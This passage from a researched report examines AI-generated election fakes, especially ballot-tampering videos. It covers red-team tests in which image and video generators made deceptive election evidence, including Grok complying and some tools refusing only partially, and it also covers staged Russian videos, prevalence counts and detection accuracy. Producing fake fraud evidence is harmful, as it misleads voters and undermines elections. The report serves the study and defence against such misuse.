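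OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told NewsGuard that the company's policies prohibit misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that it acts when it detects misuse. He also pointed to watermarks, signed data attached to each file, and internal tools that can trace a video back to Sora. Apart from the policies, these measures mostly help after a video has been made. In the replies that TIME and NewsGuard printed, neither Google nor OpenAI disputed that its tool had made the videos.

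Sora 2 has since shut down, and newer models have replaced Veo 3. The two video tests therefore can't establish how a current generator, such as Kling 4.0 or Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, would respond to the same requests.

### The Brennan Center's tests in 2026

The Brennan Center's study, which ran from February to August 2026, is much more recent but is more informative about pictures than about video. The researchers tested images, video and audio, but they have described their examples of still images and documents in the most detail.

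In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, about its method. The researchers took false stories that recur in American elections and asked chatbots to write a hundred requests for fake evidence supporting them. Most of the chatbots refused because the material would be deceptive. Grok complied, and its reply included a statement that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. In later runs, Grok still complied, but its replies omitted that statement.

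When the researchers gave the requests to AI tools, every tool made at least "a decent number" of deceptive items, according to Norden. Besides the picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, these included a forged government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible and a made-up raid on a voter registration event. Norden had expected garbled text to give the fakes away, as it might have two years earlier, but he found the text very convincing. He didn't give a failure rate for each tool, so the study can't be compared directly with the 2024 figures.

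Some of the refusals were only partial. Ahmed, another of the researchers, describes tools that produced most of what the testers had asked for but quietly left out the one detail that made the scene incriminating. Runway generated a scene of someone tampering with mail, but without the ballots. Ahmed considers this a weak barrier and suggests that an outright refusal may sometimes be better. Ballot scenes give another reason to agree with him, because most of the accusation comes from the caption. The taxi clip from Montreal spread as evidence of fraud even though no ballot was visible in it. A scene of a person doing something furtive with a pile of mail could be nearly as misleading as one that shows ballots.

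Enforcement also differed between versions of the same product. In the first round, a slower version of ChatGPT that reasons before it answers was stricter about a fake government memo than the fast version. OpenAI had removed this difference by October.

That month the Brennan Center repeated its picture requests on six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the spring, but it now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. This is a good compromise, because a cartoon still serves someone who wants an illustration but is useless as fake evidence.

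Two tools had become more permissive. Meta AI made a picture of a fake executive order restricting mail voting, which it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Google's Gemini made more realistic pictures than before and no longer put a visible watermark on them. According to EconoTimes, the other three generators changed little. The title of Ahmed and Doyle's article somewhat overstates its results, in which one tool improved, two got worse and three stayed about the same.

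OpenAI's improvement may also be narrower than it looks. Later in October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both findings can be true, because the Brennan Center tested election fraud while NewsGuard tested claims about candidates, and they may have used different versions of the generator. If both are right, OpenAI's pattern has reversed since 2024, when ChatGPT Plus blocked every candidate image but made more than half of the voting scenes, which suggests that good results on one kind of election fake don't reliably predict results on another.

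Norden told Hendrix that the Brennan Center had contacted all the major AI companies the day it published the study, and that all those that had replied were willing to talk. He was less encouraged about the promises technology companies made in an accord announced in Munich before the 2024 elections. As far as he could tell, the accord's website had disappeared and nobody had reported recently on how well the companies were keeping those promises.

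### What the testers did not measure

All these tests measure a product on particular days, and products change quickly. Grok made pictures of people holding guns on a Thursday in August 2024 and refused to the next day. Sora 2 produced a video from one request on 10 October 2025, but the same request failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October. Results also vary by chance, because each clip starts from different random noise. Repeating each request many times would show how much they vary, but only the Center for Countering Digital Hate made several attempts at every request, and it kept the best picture instead of reporting how many attempts succeeded.

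None of the testers found out whether their fakes would deceive anyone. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had its own researchers judge whether a picture could mislead, and they knew where it had come from. Rubinson and Chomnalez noticed mismatched lip movements and abrupt changes between frames in some of the Sora videos, but thought an unsuspecting viewer might still believe them. They may well be right, but testing this would require showing such viewers the clips alongside real footage.

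No one compared the tools with older methods either. A useful comparison would give the same false claim to three groups, one with a video generator, one with a phone and some printed envelopes, and one with an archive of real election footage, and then measure how long each group took and how convincing its results were. Without that comparison, we can't determine from Sora 2's 80% failure rate how much easier the tool makes a forger's job.

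AI fakes did less damage in the 2024 election than many people had feared. Technology and policy experts told PolitiFact that safeguards and legislation had helped to limit the harm. That is plausible for pictures of candidates, given that OpenAI rejected 250,000 requests for them. It is less plausible for ballot scenes, since the leading image tools made 59% of the voting pictures that testers requested in February 2024. A simpler explanation is that forgers had little need for AI. PolitiFact wrote in 2026 that they still relied largely on staged and misrepresented imagery.

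## Which fake ballot videos have circulated, and how were they made?

The best-documented fake ballot video is the staged Bucks County video, which spread in October 2024. Ballot-tampering videos made with AI also circulated in Bangladesh in February 2026, but it is unclear who made them or how many people saw them.

### The Bucks County video

The clip shows a person's hands opening white envelopes marked "Official Election Mail", taking out yellow envelopes marked "Official Election Ballot" and pulling what looks like a mail ballot from each. The person curses Donald Trump and rips up the ballots with votes for him, but puts those for Kamala Harris back in their envelopes. A green sticky note with the words "Yardley Borough" places the scene in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Tuquero notes that a real fraudster would probably not film this while calling out the votes.

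The video spread on X on Thursday 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. Residents complained to the authorities, and the Yardley police chief called the county's district attorney, Jennifer Schorn. Local officials and police publicly rejected the video within three hours, according to Goldin and colleagues. Michigan Public's *Russia is behind fake video of ballots being destroyed, U.S. officials say* reports that it drew hundreds of thousands of views on X. It is unclear how many of those views came after the denial.

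The envelopes showed that the video was fake. Genuine Bucks County envelopes are matte and kelly green on one side, but those in the video were glossy and a darker green, and none had a voter's return address. A county spokesperson also said that every genuine return envelope has a punch hole, which implies that the fake ones lacked it, though Tuquero's own comparison lists only the colour and the paper.

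The date was also wrong, since Pennsylvania law forbids officials to start processing mail ballots before 7 a.m. on Election Day, and nobody should have been opening any in October. The county's Republican Party confirmed that no mail ballots had been opened and that no election employee matched the person in the video. Its denial was especially persuasive because the supposed victims were Republican voters. Schorn's office had other reasons for calling the video fake but kept them private to avoid helping imitators.

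The video was staged with props rather than generated with AI. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, saw no signs of AI in it and suspected it was "simply staged". Siwei Lyu, who directs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, knew of no publicly available model that could produce such believable hand movements. Lyu's argument was strong in October 2024 but would be weaker now that video generators have improved. The video also resembles earlier ones from a group known for hiring actors, which is further evidence that it was staged.

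That group is a Russian disinformation operation called Storm-1516. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, attributed the video to it on the day it spread. His main evidence was that TheWakeninq, the X account that had popularised the clip, had been an early promoter of several of the operation's stories, including the first one his team tracked, in August 2023. Linvill also thought the performer had a West African accent, and Storm-1516 often recruits actors from the immigrant community in St Petersburg.

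The choice of performer may have been deliberate. Josephine Lukito, who researches Russian disinformation at the University of Texas at Austin, told Goldin and colleagues that such videos commonly use a Black actor with a foreign accent to exploit racism and anger about immigrants voting illegally.

On 25 October, three federal agencies said in a joint statement that Russian actors had "manufactured and amplified" the video. ODNI (2024), the office that oversees US intelligence, published the statement. The agencies based this conclusion on the information available to them and on earlier Russian activity, but gave no details and didn't name Storm-1516. The attribution to Russia therefore has both official and academic support, but the link to Storm-1516 depends mostly on Linvill's work. Tuquero could not trace the video's origin independently.

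The owner of the X account deleted the post after officials had rejected the video, then shared other people's posts calling it fake.

### Storm-1516's other election videos

Storm-1516 typically stages a video and then has influencers or fake news sites publish it, which hides its origin. One of its videos, which falsely accused Harris of injuring someone in a hit-and-run in 2011, appeared on the website of a San Francisco television station that doesn't exist. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Clemson connected the operation to the Russian Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021. Prigozhin had earlier created the Internet Research Agency, the best-known Russian "troll farm", and Linvill calls Storm-1516 "IRA 2.0".

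According to Logically Facts, the operation also produces deepfakes, so its makers probably had access to AI tools in 2024. They still used an actor and printed envelopes for the ballot scene.

A week after the Bucks County video, a 20-second clip appeared of a man who says he is from Haiti. He shows several Georgia identity cards and claims to have voted for Harris in two counties. NTD's *Georgia Secretary of State Says Video Alleging Voter Fraud Is Fake* reports that one post of the clip had more than 830,000 views by 1 November.

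The names and birth dates on the identity cards were legible, which made the story easy to check. On the evening of 31 October, Lead Stories (2024) entered them into Georgia's online voter lookup and found no registration. PolitiFact also found no match in either county. The Secretary of State's office looked up one of the driving licences and determined that it was fake, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Brad Raffensperger, the Secretary of State, called the video false that night, within hours of his office learning about it. The federal agencies attributed the video to Russian influence actors the next day, in a joint statement released by ODNI (2024).

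CBS News' *U.S. officials say Russia was behind fake video of alleged voter fraud* reports that the owner of the anonymous X account that posted the video got it from a source who regularly paid for uploads and was believed to be in Australia. This claim comes from one anonymous person, but it fits the operation's usual method. Linvill saw striking similarities to earlier Storm-1516 videos, so the man in the video was probably an actor, although the agencies wrote only that Russians had "manufactured" the clip.

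Mira Terada, the president of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, posted the third video on 3 November, two days before the election. It is an interview in which an anonymous person, supposedly a former aide to Arizona's Secretary of State, Adrian Fontes, alleges that state leaders were planning to rig the vote for Harris, partly by creating fake overseas ballots and changing the voter rolls. WFAA's *Whistleblower video alleging Arizona vote rigging is part of Russian disinformation campaign* reports that the video went viral on X. Lead Stories (2024) reports that Linvill called it a Russian fake on the day Terada posted it and pointed to the coordinated timing of the posts promoting it. On 4 November, officials blamed Russian influence actors in a joint statement published by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and noted that Fontes's office had already rejected the claim.

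The Arizona video is the only one of the three with some evidence of AI use. Check Your Fact's *Are Arizona Leaders Planning To ‘Rig’ The Election* (2024) describes a scan with a TrueMedia.org detector, which indicated that the audio was AI-generated. Deep Media, a company that sells detection software, reported "strong evidence of manipulation" in both the sound and the picture in its *Deepfake Detection Report* (2024), but did not explain what the evidence was. These results suggest that AI was used but don't prove it, because people who film anonymous sources often alter the voice to hide who is speaking, and a detector might mistake that alteration for AI.

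In the Georgia and Arizona clips, a person describes fraud, but nobody destroys, stuffs or forges a ballot, so strictly speaking they are not ballot-tampering videos. Describing the fraud lets the makers allege a much larger crime than a camera could show, and it can also leave less to check. Officials could compare the Bucks County envelopes with real ones and look up the Georgia licences, but they could not look up an unnamed aide.

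### A 2020 fake that returned in 2022

An older video purports to show someone hacking into state voter websites and using the stolen data to forge absentee ballots through a federal programme for military and overseas voters. Czopek (2022), in *Recirculated 2020 video was a simulation*, traced it to a campaign to influence the 2020 election. US prosecutors charged two Iranian nationals over that campaign in November 2021.

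The hackers had broken into one state's voter registration website and stolen data from it. They then used the data to simulate further break-ins on their own server and recorded the result. According to the Justice Department, the ballot programme could not have been used in the way the video implies. Including real stolen data may have made the video more convincing than a complete invention.

Almost a year after the indictment, on 29 October 2022, a panellist named Mark Cook played the video at a Florida conference featuring well-known election deniers. He said it was real and was the work of "an Iranian whistleblower". His account made the supposed leak sound more authentic because of its Iranian origin, which should have been a warning. Recordings of the talk circulated widely before the midterm elections on 8 November. The Associated Press published a fact-check on 7 November, and Czopek's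 followed two days after the vote.

This case shows a limit of fast corrections. The facts were public long before Cook played the video, but anyone who had missed or forgotten the indictment could still mistake the video for a new leak.

### Houston, Lancaster and the 2026 midterms

On Election Day 2026, an X account in the name of Jonathan Gregory posted that the FBI had raided a Houston storage warehouse and found more than 20,000 fraudulent ballots, all marked for Democrats. The post had three pictures and no video. Lead Stories' *FBI Did NOT Find More Than 20,000 Fraudulent Ballots in Houston* (2026) reports that the FBI denied the story the same day. Gregory's Facebook page lists him as a "comedian" with a 1 April birthday, but some of his accounts have no comedy disclaimer. A reader who saw only the X post could easily have missed that it was a joke.

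People reposted the claim almost 10,000 times, according to *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News that draws on American coverage. It quotes an American reporter who noticed that the supposed FBI vehicle had the markings of the Atlanta office and that the ballots came from San Francisco. These mistakes would fit recycled photographs, but they don't rule out AI.

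Two days later, another X account posted a three-minute video of Heather Adams, the district attorney of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, announcing an investigation into about 2,500 voter registration applications. Adams says 60% of those investigated so far were fraudulent. The caption began with "BREAKING" and demanded arrests. The footage is authentic but shows a press conference from 25 October 2024, the day after the Bucks County video spread. Lead Stories confirmed this with Adams's office on the day of the post (*Video Does NOT Prove 2026 Massive Voter Registration Fraud Scheme in Pennsylvania*, 2026). The case had ended more than six months before the midterms.

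This miscaptioned video is harder to dismiss than a fake because Adams did say everything in it and had found fraud involving registration forms. The date was false, and the claim that someone would have used the forms to cast fraudulent mail ballots came from the caption.

Other ballot stories in 2026 were invented outright. Payne (2026), in *675 Ballots For Spencer Pratt Were NOT Found In Dumpster*, examined a report of discarded ballots in "San Recto", a Californian community that doesn't exist. In October, people shared a claim that dozens of Pennsylvania election workers had admitted to destroying Trump ballots on a former governor's orders. Lead Stories classed the story as satire (*Dozens of Pennsylvania Election Workers Did NOT Say Tom Wolf*, 2026).

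### Generated ballot-tampering videos

The clearest examples of AI-generated ballot-tampering videos that circulated come from Bangladesh's general election of 12 February 2026. The Dhaka Tribune describes entirely AI-generated videos of people stamping ballot papers. Bangladeshi voters mark their choice with a rubber stamp, so a person stamping one paper after another appears to be stuffing the ballot box. Detection tools flagged visible inconsistencies in the videos, but the newspaper reports that many viewers believed they were real, presumably based on comments and shares rather than a survey.

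Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, found fabricated videos accusing Bangladesh's election commission of filling ballot boxes in advance. It did not say how these videos were made, but it identified others from the same campaign as AI-generated, including one of a retired Pakistani officer urging people not to vote for a party.

Real footage of training exercises was also shared there as if it showed ballot box theft. One video had at least 170,000 views and 1,100 shares, according to Dismislab, and its caption urged people to stay home and boycott the election.

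No AI-generated ballot-tampering video seems to have become prominent in the United States in 2025 or 2026. The closest cases are the AI-generated clip of masked police at a polling station, which shows no tampering, and the AI-generated still image of a California ballot box. TIME's shredder clip and NewsGuard's Moldovan clip don't count because testers made them and never presented them as real.

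### Did the makers need AI?

The table compares the main cases. Time to correction runs from the first known post to the first public denial by an official, researcher or fact-checker. For the 2020 video, it runs from the replay.

| Case | Method | Origin | Reach | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged military ballots, 2020, replayed in October 2022 | Staged, with a simulated hack | Iranian hackers, according to US prosecutors | Circulated widely, no count | Nine days, though the 2021 indictment was already public |
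| Bucks County, October 2024 | Staged with props | Russian actors, probably Storm-1516 | Hundreds of thousands of views on X | Within three hours |
| Georgia voter, October 2024 | Probably staged, with a fake licence | Russian influence actors | More than 830,000 views on one post | Same day |
| Arizona aide, November 2024 | Fake interview, possibly with AI audio | Russian influence actors | Viral on X, no count | Same day |
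| Stamped ballots, Bangladesh, February 2026 | Generated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ballot-box snatching, Bangladesh, February 2026 | Miscaptioned security drill | Unknown | At least 170,000 views | Unknown |
| Houston ballots, November 2026 | Text with three pictures | Self-described comedian | Almost 10,000 reposts | Same day |
| Lancaster County, November 2026 | Miscaptioned press conference | X account | Unknown | Same day |

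Fake ballot videos can reach a large audience without AI. Only one of the eight cases is known to be fully AI-generated, and the two with the highest view counts probably used actors. According to Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends*, nine fact-checking organisations in Bangladesh debunked 1,185 pieces of political misinformation around the election. AI played a part in only about 12% of those related to the vote.

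AI may still make a difference. Half of the cases in the table date from 2024 or earlier, before tools like Veo 3 could generate a convincing ballot scene with sound. Storm-1516 also had actors, money and a distribution network. AI would be most useful to people without those resources, such as someone working alone who wants a video of a particular event and has no suitable old footage. The cases from 2026 are a better guide to what people do now that such tools are cheap, but there are only four of them, and one had no video.

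The known cases are also not a random sample. Fact-checkers usually investigate claims that have already spread, and publish when they can reach a verdict. Linvill's team was watching accounts linked to Storm-1516, so it was more likely to notice that group's staged videos than a clip from an unknown individual. AI fakes could be overrepresented, because those with a visible fault or a watermark are easy to identify, or underrepresented, because a very good one might pass as real footage and never be recorded as a fake.

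The correction times are probably shorter than is typical, for a similar reason. A fake has a correction time only if somebody corrected it, and the easiest cases to document are those that a county, a state or the FBI promptly denied. A video that names no place, spreads in a private group chat or comes from a country with few fact-checkers could circulate for weeks without appearing in any such table.

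## How common are AI-generated election fakes, and how do they spread?

AI-generated images are a regular but small part of election posts, and most of them reach few viewers. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.9% of the election-related images collected were AI-generated, and that such images drew only 0.5% of the views on X. The study covered still images, not video. Most other counts cover incidents, false claims or campaign advertisements, and can't be converted into a share of what voters see.

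### How researchers count fakes

The most direct method is to collect posts about an election and run a detector on them. This gives the share of images that are fake, because it counts the real ones too. But detectors make mistakes, and when fakes are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images are AI-generated, and a detector catches 78% of those and wrongly flags 0.8% of the real ones, which are roughly the rates in the Canadian study. It would flag 78 fakes and 79 real images. Anyone using a detector to look for something as rare as a ballot-tampering video would therefore need people to check each flagged clip.

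Researchers usually select posts by searching for keywords such as candidates' names, so they could easily miss a ballot clip whose caption doesn't name anyone.

Counting entries in fact-checkers' archives avoids relying on a detector alone, because a person has examined each case. The archives contain only what fact-checkers chose to investigate, so they can't show how common fakes are among all posts. They are more useful for comparing AI with older methods. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected several such comparisons in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the 2024 US election, the News Literacy Project found "cheap fakes", made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated content. The ratio was about ten to one at an Indian fact-checking organisation and more than 20 to one in Bangladesh.

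Incident databases collect cases mostly from news reports and fact-checks. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a count of 215 cases in 2024 across 50 countries with competitive national elections. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) found 231 deepfakes about the US presidential election alone. The detector in Canada flagged about 11,000 images in six days. A database contains only the cases somebody thought were worth reporting, so its total depends heavily on how hard people looked.

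Databases can also miss ballot scenes. Postiglione and colleagues screened items for whether they showed or mentioned a political figure, so a video of an anonymous election worker could be excluded. They also dropped 59 of their initial 414 items because the posts were no longer online, so a fake that a platform removes quickly may be missing from this kind of data. Only 38 of the final 231 items were videos.

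### Canada's 2025 election

Livernoche and colleagues collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around Canada's election on the 28th. A detector flagged 7.9% of the images on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky as AI-generated, though the Reddit sample had only 1,440 posts.

To measure the detector's errors, the researchers tested it on 1,220 images from the same data that people had checked by hand. It was right about 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fakes. The researchers concluded that 5.9% was probably an underestimate. A standard correction supports this:

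true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.059 − 0.008) / (0.779 − 0.008) ≈ 6.6%

The same correction lowers Bluesky's figure slightly, to 1.8%, because false alarms make up more of the total where fakes are rarer.

The study uses "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, including memes and art. A language model sorted the flagged images by their apparent message, and 49.4% were benign or non-political. The researchers call this "most", though it is just under half. They note that many of the non-political images were simple logo edits or overlays. AI-generated images made up 9.2% of image posts from right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those from left-leaning accounts.

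AI-generated images made up 7.9% of the image posts on X but drew 0.5% of the views, so the average AI-generated image got about a seventeenth as many views as the average image of other kinds. Part of this gap may arise because news organisations and party leaders have large followings and probably post mostly photographs. Defamatory, hateful and other politically harmful fakes accounted for 0.1% of views.

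The exception is a category the researchers call "fabricated", meaning realistic pictures that imitate news. These were less common but drew more views than most of the other political categories. A fake ballot-tampering scene would probably belong in this category, so the low average for all AI images may understate how widely it would spread.

The US figure for 2024 appears to be higher than Canada's. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 12% of the images in X posts about that year's presidential election were AI-generated. The study behind that estimate used a general-purpose language model to detect AI images, so the difference could come from the method.

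### The 2024 elections

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use that WIRED magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They judged that 39 involved no intent to deceive, although many people had expected deceptive deepfakes to be widespread in that year's elections. In one of the 39, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read out messages he had typed.

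For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also found that WIRED had listed a staged video with a hired actor as AI-generated. The costs are only estimates, and they acknowledge that the database may be missing many cases, but their conclusion fits PolitiFact's review of the same year.

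Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, offer a different explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. The creators they interviewed in India mostly wanted to persuade people, and often made their use of AI obvious. One consultant said his team had made a picture of a candidate look cartoonish because the message worked whether or not viewers thought the image was real.

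The interviewees said the main restraints on deception were the law, their reputations and whether a fake fitted what the audience already knew. The owner of a successful Instagram page said he would lose work if his industry caught him doing something shady. These restraints would be weaker for a ballot-tampering video. In India, the legal fear was mostly of defamation charges, which an invented election worker can't bring. Daepp and colleagues also found that legal and reputational risks did little to restrain foreign or anonymous actors, who are the most likely to make such a video. A story about stolen votes also fits what many viewers already believe.

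The interviews can't establish how common deception was. The researchers spoke to creators only in India, and people who make deceptive fakes have good reasons not to admit it.

### The 2026 midterms

NewsGuard's *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker* follows false claims about the US midterms. EconoTimes reported that by 26 October the tracker had recorded 432 appearances of 32 claims on 12 platforms, and that 14 of the claims alleged election fraud. These figures cover false election claims in general, and the tracker doesn't show how many involved AI. X accounted for 57% of the appearances, but that may partly reflect where NewsGuard's staff looked.

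AI use by campaigns is easier to count because advertisers pay for distribution. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, identified 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads in May 2026 and 164 by early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By mid-October it had found 220, with at least $137 million behind them (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). The latest total is $187 million, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Spending in the 2024 cycle was about $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

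The project finds these ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own monitoring, so it misses any that nobody noticed. In May it looked mainly for deepfakes, but by September it was also looking for other AI visuals, which may explain some of the growth. Spending on AI ads is also a small part of campaign advertising. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put it at $19.7 million or more, about 1% of the nearly $2 billion total.

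Gueorguieva and colleagues studied the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025. They found that AI-generated text and images became significantly more common, that challengers used them more than incumbents did, and that campaigns often failed to disclose them. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos also carried no disclosure.

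None of these campaign figures measures fake evidence of fraud. An openly sponsored advertisement names its sponsor, even when it doesn't mention AI. CCTV News describes one in which AI versions of New York's governor and the city's mayor tell viewers not to talk about affordability, with the name of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, in the corner. Viewers can take his motives into account, and his opponents can respond to him. The maker of a fake ballot-tampering video has to stay hidden, because the video must pass as evidence that a witness happened to record. Someone can make an advertisement more like such a video by cropping out the sponsor's name and reposting it.

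### How a clip spreads

Fakes often start with small accounts. In Canada, the X accounts that posted the most AI-generated images had modest followings, while accounts with many followers posted few. NewsGuard traced 17 of the 32 midterm claims in its tracker to X. Some people run many small accounts at once. NewsGuard's *Reports* describe a Chinese network of 294 fake accounts on Threads that could be used to push Taiwanese voters towards China.

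Most posts from small accounts don't spread unless a larger account repeats them. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns X, shared several of the false midterm claims that NewsGuard identified. NewsGuard found that 93.1% of its sample carried no Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate. Thirteen posts did have one, which implies a sample of about 190 if the percentage refers to posts. The share of small-account fakes that larger accounts repeated is unknown in the Canadian data, because the researchers left out reposts.

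EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) describes a study of 237,180 fact-checked cascades (posts together with their reposts) on X. Displaying a fact-checking note reduced a post's later spread by 61.2% on average, but the note system reduced total engagement by only 14.9%. Most sharing probably took place before a note appeared or on posts that never received one.

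Clips often lose their labels when users copy them to another platform. The masked-police clip lost its AI label on the way from TikTok to X. The story about Pennsylvania election workers destroying Trump ballots came from a Facebook page in the "comedian" category and spread elsewhere without that disclaimer, according to Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026). NewsGuard's 432 appearances average 13 or 14 per claim, so if the original's label is lost in copying, most of what people see would be unlabeled. Daepp and colleagues note that most video platforms have no reverse search, which makes it hard for fact-checkers to trace a clip to its source.

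Recommendation software then shows some posts to people who don't follow the account. Outsiders have difficulty studying this step because public view counts don't separate recommended views from others. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reviewed six platforms before the midterms and found that researchers have little or no access to the platforms' AI systems, EconoTimes reports. The higher view counts for "fabricated" images in Canada might come from recommendations, but they could equally come from users sharing realistic pictures more.

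Politicians and news outlets can repeat a claim to people who never saw the original post. By 26 October, NewsGuard's tracker listed 64 websites and 24 national cable news segments. There were far fewer segments than social media posts, which numbered in the hundreds, but one broadcast can reach far more people than a typical post. A politician can also skip the earlier steps. In 2024, Donald Trump shared AI-generated pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, taken from a post labeled as satire. His post also included two real photographs of a supporter, which made the collection harder to dismiss.

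### Was supply ever the limit?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distributing misinformation has always been harder than making it. Creators compete for limited attention, and AI doesn't make distribution easier. Whether people accept a false story also depends more on whether they already agree with it than on the quality of the evidence. On this view, extra fakes mostly reach partisans who already consume a lot of misinformation.

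Others think cheap, realistic fakes change the volume and speed of misinformation. Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen told Xinhua that influence operations can now buy, "for super, super cheap", quality that was impossible in 2016. She added that they can keep altering a post until a version gets past moderation.

Daepp and colleagues agree that people could often make realistic fakes without AI, but they found that AI helps propagandists work in more languages, turn text into video and vary their posts enough to avoid detection. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared the result to an attack that overloads a website, calling it "a denial of service on the democratic language". A large volume of fakes could therefore do harm by taking up attention and fact-checkers' time, even if few people believe any one of them.

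The cost figures fit both arguments. A government or campaign that wants one ballot-tampering video can easily afford a few hundred dollars. But a hundred different videos might cost $30,000 by the older methods and at most about $455 at the list prices of the leading hosted generators. That saving matters only to someone who can get a hundred videos seen. Spending on the AI advertisements of 2026 averaged about $620,000 each, presumably nearly all of it for distribution.

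Some evidence suggests that cheaper tools increase the number of fakes. In Bangladesh, deepfakes made up less than 5% of deepfakes and cheap fakes combined in the earlier count, whereas about 12% of the vote-related misinformation that fact-checkers debunked around the 2026 election involved AI. The two counts use different categories, so the size of the increase is uncertain. In the United States, 149 of the 231 deepfakes that Postiglione and colleagues collected date from six days in August 2024. They link the burst to the approaching Democratic convention, but X had also added an image generator to Grok that month. Either could be the cause, and journalists were probably collecting examples of Grok's images at the time.

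There is much weaker evidence that fakes get more attention as they become more common. In Canada, AI-generated images made up a far larger share of posts than of views, which is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. The number of separate false stories doesn't seem to have risen sharply either. NewsGuard catalogued 100 false election claims between 1 September and 18 November 2024, compared with 32 on its midterm tracker a week before the 2026 vote. These counts are evidence against the idea that AI has multiplied the number of false stories, but they don't show a decline, because a presidential election attracts more interest than midterms and NewsGuard may have changed its criteria.

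The importance of speed is harder to judge. Sora 2 could make a clip in under five minutes, but the makers of the best-known ballot fakes chose when to release them, so they didn't need to be fast. Speed would matter more after an unexpected event, such as the scanner failure in Westchester County, when a faker has only a few hours before officials explain what happened. In a similar case in Taiwan involving text, a mistranslated government alert described a satellite launch as a missile, and people used a flurry of AI-varied posts to try to shape how the public understood it.

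Most of this evidence also predates good video generators. The 78 cases and the interviews are from 2024 or earlier, and the Canadian sample is from the month before Google released Veo 3. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about ballot-tampering videos rests on demand and distribution, which better video doesn't directly change. But the Canadian result for "fabricated" images suggests that realism helps a fake spread, and video generators have become much more realistic since.

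## Can people, chatbots or software recognise generated video?

People recognise generated video only a little better than chance. In three experiments with clips from 2025 and 2026 generators, viewers classified 60 to 64% of clips correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Chatbots missed most generated videos that had no visible watermark, and detection software that does well on general test sets did much worse on political video. The experiments mostly used speeches, scenery and everyday scenes, so they are only indirect evidence of how people or software would judge a ballot-tampering video.

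### What people can see

In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) cites their analysis as evidence that human accuracy is near chance. The analysis came out before Veo 3 and Sora 2, so newer experiments are a better guide to generated video. There is less evidence for the more alarming claim in *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) that good deepfakes confuse untrained viewers 75.5% of the time. The paper attributes this figure to meta-analyses but cites a single 2020 experiment with face swaps.

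*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the new experiments. In November 2025, 973 US adults each watched 18 clips about health, the environment or entertainment. Half the clips were real, and half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Every generated clip had a real counterpart on the same topic, and no participant saw both.

Sarfraz and colleagues showed 36 clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. Shykula and colleagues showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, five-second clips of one person speaking, from seven generators that included Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. The researchers didn't record who took part, but estimate from the timing of the 232 sessions that there were about 118 people.

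| Experiment | Viewers | Generated clips judged correctly | Real clips judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 61.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 57% | 64% | 60% |
| Shykula and colleagues | about 118 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64.3% |

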